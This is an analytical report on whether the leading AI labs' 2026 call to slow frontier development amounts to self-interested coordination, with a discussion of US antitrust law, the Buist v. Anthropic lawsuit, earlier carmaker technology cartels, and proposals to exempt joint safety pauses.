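Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow the industry while they are in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing its stock market listing. In a shorter version, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, because bank supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

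The timing fits either a company that wants to protect its lead or a sincere one. Based on Armstrong and colleagues' model, a clear leader may be the first to favour slowing down even if it cares only about safety. Hassabis and Musk also endorsed the essay, although a freeze that protected Anthropic from its rivals would hurt their companies. The charge of self-interest is therefore more convincing against the four labs as a group than against Anthropic alone.

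Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that critics told NPR a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others were trying to catch up. Similarly, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

If only the four leading labs slow down, smaller companies get more time to catch up. The leaders gain if the limit also stops the followers, for example by banning everyone from going beyond a level of capability that the leaders have already reached. The labs would confirm the charge if they lobbied for such a limit, opposed exemptions for smaller companies, or raised prices together once the slowdown began. The charge would be much harder to maintain if the labs held back while open-weight developers closed the gap.

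OpenAI and Anthropic have largely failed Sacks's test of slowing down without waiting for the government. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic let evaluators in, but neither visibly slowed its research. Labs trapped in a race would also have failed this test. Sacks also suggested that the companies' appeal might be "an election-season psyop". That suggestion has held up less well, because both companies published their most detailed plans almost four weeks after the vote on 3 November.

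### Avoiding stricter rules

The day after the endorsements, Berkowitz suggested another motive. Data centres were unpopular, members of Congress wanted to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause that would make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz wrote that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

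This would be a more cautious form of coordination on growth, in which the labs would accept mild limits together to prevent severe ones. The White House accord fits this description closely, as does OpenAI's flexibility in Congress, where Lehane said the company would support "whatever we can get through". One of the proposals he favoured, Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would have temporarily overridden state laws.

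Amodei's second essay is harder to explain as an attempt to head off regulation. A company with only that aim could have stopped at the accord, which the president had accepted in place of new rules. Instead, Amodei asked for a law with a speed limit, wanted the states to be free to go further, and refused to trade away liability. But taking these positions did Anthropic little harm while Congress was unlikely to pass such a law.

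The two companies may therefore have had different motives, and their responses to a serious bill would help distinguish them. If Congress came close to passing an enforceable speed limit and the labs worked together to weaken it, that would confirm that their earlier support was meant to avoid regulation. The best evidence against that view would be a lab lobbying for the limit even though it would delay the lab's own next model.

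## Proven cases of collusion over technology, and the lawsuit against the labs

Six days after the heads of the four leading labs endorsed slower development, subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement. Rivals are rarely accused of coordinating how fast a technology improves, but regulators have brought two such cases against carmakers. Both cases left a record of how the coordination allegedly worked and how it was discovered.

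### What the law counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements between independent parties. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't break section 1, however much its customers wanted it.

The parties need not write the agreement down or even discuss it. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1939, a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their films for less than 25 cents or in double bills. A distributor that complied alone risked losing business to the others. The distributors largely complied together, and the Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed the letter with each other.

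Purely tacit coordination is usually lawful in the United States, because there is no agreement to punish. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". Judges would also struggle to remedy it, since they can hardly order a firm to ignore what it knows about its rivals.

A court would therefore answer a narrower question than whether the labs coordinate. Labs that held back only because each feared retaliation would be coordinating on restraint, but section 1 would probably not cover them. It also generally doesn't cover joint lobbying. In a 1961 dispute between railways and trucking companies, the Supreme Court held that competitors may campaign together for laws that suit them. Labs could coordinate on growth through joint lobbying for years without breaking antitrust law.

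### How plaintiffs show an agreement

Plaintiffs rarely have a signed agreement as evidence, so they ask courts to infer collusion from conduct. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The companies had stayed out, but each had its own reasons to avoid an expensive fight elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint, ruling that parallel conduct alone is not enough and that plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible.

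Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". They include communication between rivals about the matter in question, and conduct that would make no sense for a firm unless its rivals did the same, such as refusing profitable business. A shared motive carries less weight, because firms with few competitors nearly always have a motive to compete less. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California said that merely taking part in trade association meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement.

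A plausible complaint can still fail for lack of proof. Customers of four American phone companies alleged that the companies had exchanged price information through a trade association and then raised text-message prices while costs were falling. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2010. One of the best pieces of evidence the customers found in the companies' files was an email in which a T-Mobile executive called a price rise "colusive". In 2015 the same court ruled for the companies, because the email was consistent with T-Mobile simply following its rivals.

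### Smog control in California

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls for cars.

The companies had agreed in 1955 to share their pollution-control patents without charging each other. According to the complaint, they also agreed to install new devices on the same date, to limit what they paid outsiders for patents, and not to seek individual publicity for their solutions. Under such terms, a company would have gained little over its rivals by finding a better device, so it would have had little reason to look for one.

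In its main examples, the government alleged that the carmakers delayed the nationwide introduction of a device that recycles engine fumes until their 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier. It also alleged that they then agreed to try to put off exhaust controls until the 1967 models. In June 1964 California approved four devices made by outside companies, which made such controls compulsory on 1966 models. Within about two months, the carmakers announced that they could meet the deadline with their own equipment.

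A grand jury in Los Angeles had examined the evidence, and government lawyers considered criminal charges before the Justice Department chose to file a civil suit. Much of the detail became public in 1971, when a congressman placed a confidential Justice Department memo in the Congressional Record.

The companies denied wrongdoing but settled before trial through a consent decree, which a judge approved in October 1969. The decree prohibited them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license existing patents free of charge. For ten years it also restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. The case is strong evidence that rivals held a technology back, but not proof, because no court established the facts.

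### Diesel cleaning in Europe

The European case is firmer because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from June 2009 to October 2014 on a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. A car that uses more of the solution can clean its exhaust better, but it needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

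At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much solution an average car would use. Each could then expect its rivals not to compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although all had the technology to do so. Der Spiegel reported in 2017 that an Audi email had warned against an "arms race" over tank sizes.

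Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and so escaped a fine of about €727 million. Volkswagen had to pay about €502 million and BMW €373 million. The Commission reduced the fines partly because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development. It also told the companies which parts of their joint work were lawful, such as standardising the tank's filler neck.

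### The traces that coordination left

Ivaldi and colleagues considered collusion on research very unlikely, yet the European carmakers sustained it for more than five years. Colluding was easier for them than it would be for AI labs, because few drivers pay extra for cleaner exhaust. A carmaker that broke the agreement would have won few customers, and it might also have shown regulators that stricter standards were feasible, which would have cost every carmaker money. A lab that broke a similar agreement would get a more capable model, which is what its customers pay for.

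A closer parallel in AI would be an agreement not to compete on safety measures. If one lab showed that an expensive safeguard was workable, lawmakers might require it of every lab, so all the labs could gain if none tried to develop it.

| Trace | Smog control (alleged) | Diesel cleaning (admitted) | Frontier labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where rivals met | Trade association | Regular technical meetings | Safety talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
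| What they fixed | Installation dates | Tank sizes and refill distances | No known date or limit |
| What they held back | Devices they could have installed sooner | Cleaning beyond the legal minimum | Some unreleased models, amid frequent launches |
| How it came to light | Grand jury investigation | Daimler's confession | The labs disclosed their talks; no deal on speed is known |

In both car cases, the companies coordinated on something specific that rivals could check in a finished car. Labs would find a limit on research much harder to check, so they would probably need more elaborate arrangements, which would leave more evidence. No agreed date, ceiling or quota is known, which counts against an existing deal on pace. But the European cartel stayed hidden for years, so a few months without a leak is only weak evidence that no deal exists.

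The carmakers' sudden progress in 1964 suggests another test. If labs were secretly holding back, an outsider's breakthrough should prompt several of them to release finished models within weeks. Researchers would need to know how long those models had been ready, because labs that were racing might release unfinished ones just as quickly.

### Buist v. Anthropic

The subscribers filed Buist v. Anthropic on 18 September 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The defendants are Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The four named plaintiffs come from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

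According to Huamani, the plaintiffs accept that any lab may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which the companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability".

The plaintiffs' theory is unusual because it needs no secret meeting. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. The complaint relies only on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

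The complaint also alleges that the coordination began in July, when senior employees signed the statement on pacing. In a newsletter post about the case, Hetzscholdt (2026) published an analysis written by ChatGPT-5.6 that mentions an alleged working group operating since the same month. According to the analysis, there is enough detail for a respectable argument under Twombly but not enough to prove an illegal agreement, and SpaceXAI seems less closely connected to the private talks than the other three companies.

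Making the statements in public does not protect the labs. The Texas cinema case shows that rivals can form a conspiracy by accepting an invitation that each knows the others have received. But the distributors in that case received precise terms and largely followed them, whereas Amodei's essay left the limits on speed to be negotiated later, and the labs kept launching models. The evidence that the companies agreed to talk is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they agreed to slow down.

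The plaintiffs emphasize the labs' remarks about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and the next day Lehane confirmed that the companies were already talking. According to Stan, the complaint presents the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to proceed as proof of intent.

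A more innocent reading is at least as natural, since people who ask permission to make an agreement usually have not made it yet. Altman was also describing work to give the public confidence in AI safety, which could mean sharing test results rather than slowing development. The remarks show that the companies saw a legal risk in some kinds of cooperation, but not which kinds had begun.

### The difficulty of proving harm

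The weakest part of the subscribers' case is proving harm. They received the chatbots they paid for, and complain that these will improve more slowly than they would have under competition. Most of the alleged agreement was six days old when they sued. To claim damages, they would have to estimate which models would have been released without the agreement, and when. The labs' launches that autumn also make a slowdown harder to show.

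The government can punish an illegal agreement that never took effect, but private plaintiffs seeking damages must show a loss. After the smog-control settlement, farmers sought damages from the carmakers for crops they said pollution had harmed. An appeals court ruled in 1973 that the farmers could not claim triple damages, because they were outside the market where competition had allegedly suffered. Subscribers are better placed to claim damages than the farmers were, because they buy directly from the labs. Their request for an injunction is easier to support than their claim for damages, since they need to show only a threat of harm.

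The sums could still be large. Suppose slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less. Each subscriber would lose $12 in a year. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million, which the court would triple to $360 million.

No ruling in the case was known as of early December 2026. If the companies ask the court to dismiss it, the judge will apply the Twombly standard. A dismissal would reveal little about whether the labs coordinate, because it would mean only that the complaint lacked enough supporting facts. If the case survives, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about launch dates and computing power. Internal messages exposed the no-poach agreements of the 2000s, and in this case they could provide much of the evidence outsiders now lack.

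### The case for protecting safety cooperation

Labs may avoid cooperation that a court would have allowed because they fear being sued. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this fear deters labs from testing models jointly, sharing information about accidents, and pooling computing power for safety work. There is little evidence for this effect. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that antitrust concerns might explain this, though each lab also had a commercial reason to hide its unreleased models.

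A joint pause faces a more serious legal obstacle because it looks like an agreement to limit output, which courts condemn automatically. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. Even under this rule, safety might not be an acceptable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

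Felstead examines a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a safety test. Its rivals learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The antitrust risk is small if each lab decides for itself whether to pause. The risk is greater if each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor that triggers the pauses, and greatest if the labs make a formal agreement with one another.

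Commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties help each lab trust the others to keep to a pause, but a plaintiff would also use them as evidence of an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, labs often need good monitoring to sustain restraint. The law therefore discourages the kind of pause most likely to work. It tolerates purely tacit restraint, but four labs would struggle to sustain that.

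### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption.

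Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, now chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted that the companies could sincerely ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves.

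The two requests are consistent, because a lab trapped in a race would accept either a law or an agreement that bound its rivals. Anthropic had already asked regulators in 2024 to clarify which safety cooperation was lawful, so it did not invent the legal worry when it called for pacing in 2026. But the 2024 request was for guidance, whereas an exemption for a joint slowdown would let competitors decide how much competition customers get. Critics are reasonable to worry about giving them that power, even if the labs are sincere.

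Antitrust specialists mostly favour guidance over an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled experts with varied political views. Nearly all rejected a special law, and many wanted advice from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1988, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards meeting with 230 new members and won, by four votes, a decision to keep plastic pipes out of a safety code.

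Existing law may allow much of the safety work. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Companies can request a business review, in which they describe a plan and the Justice Department explains how it views the legal risk. Felstead also wants the department and the Federal Trade Commission to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson opposed the withdrawal, and the agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

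Agency guidance would not have prevented the Buist lawsuit, because it does not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. Felstead therefore suggests amending a law on joint research that already limits private plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. That law excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add a temporary exception, open to review, for pauses that demonstrably reduce a specific danger. Another model is a 2015 law that exempts companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyberattacks, but it does not cover limits on development.

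Felstead would prefer a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified levels of capability. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they would need no exemption for that pause. One expert in the Chamber's poll also preferred regulation in advance, arguing that major developers had shown they could not be relied on to prevent the risks themselves.
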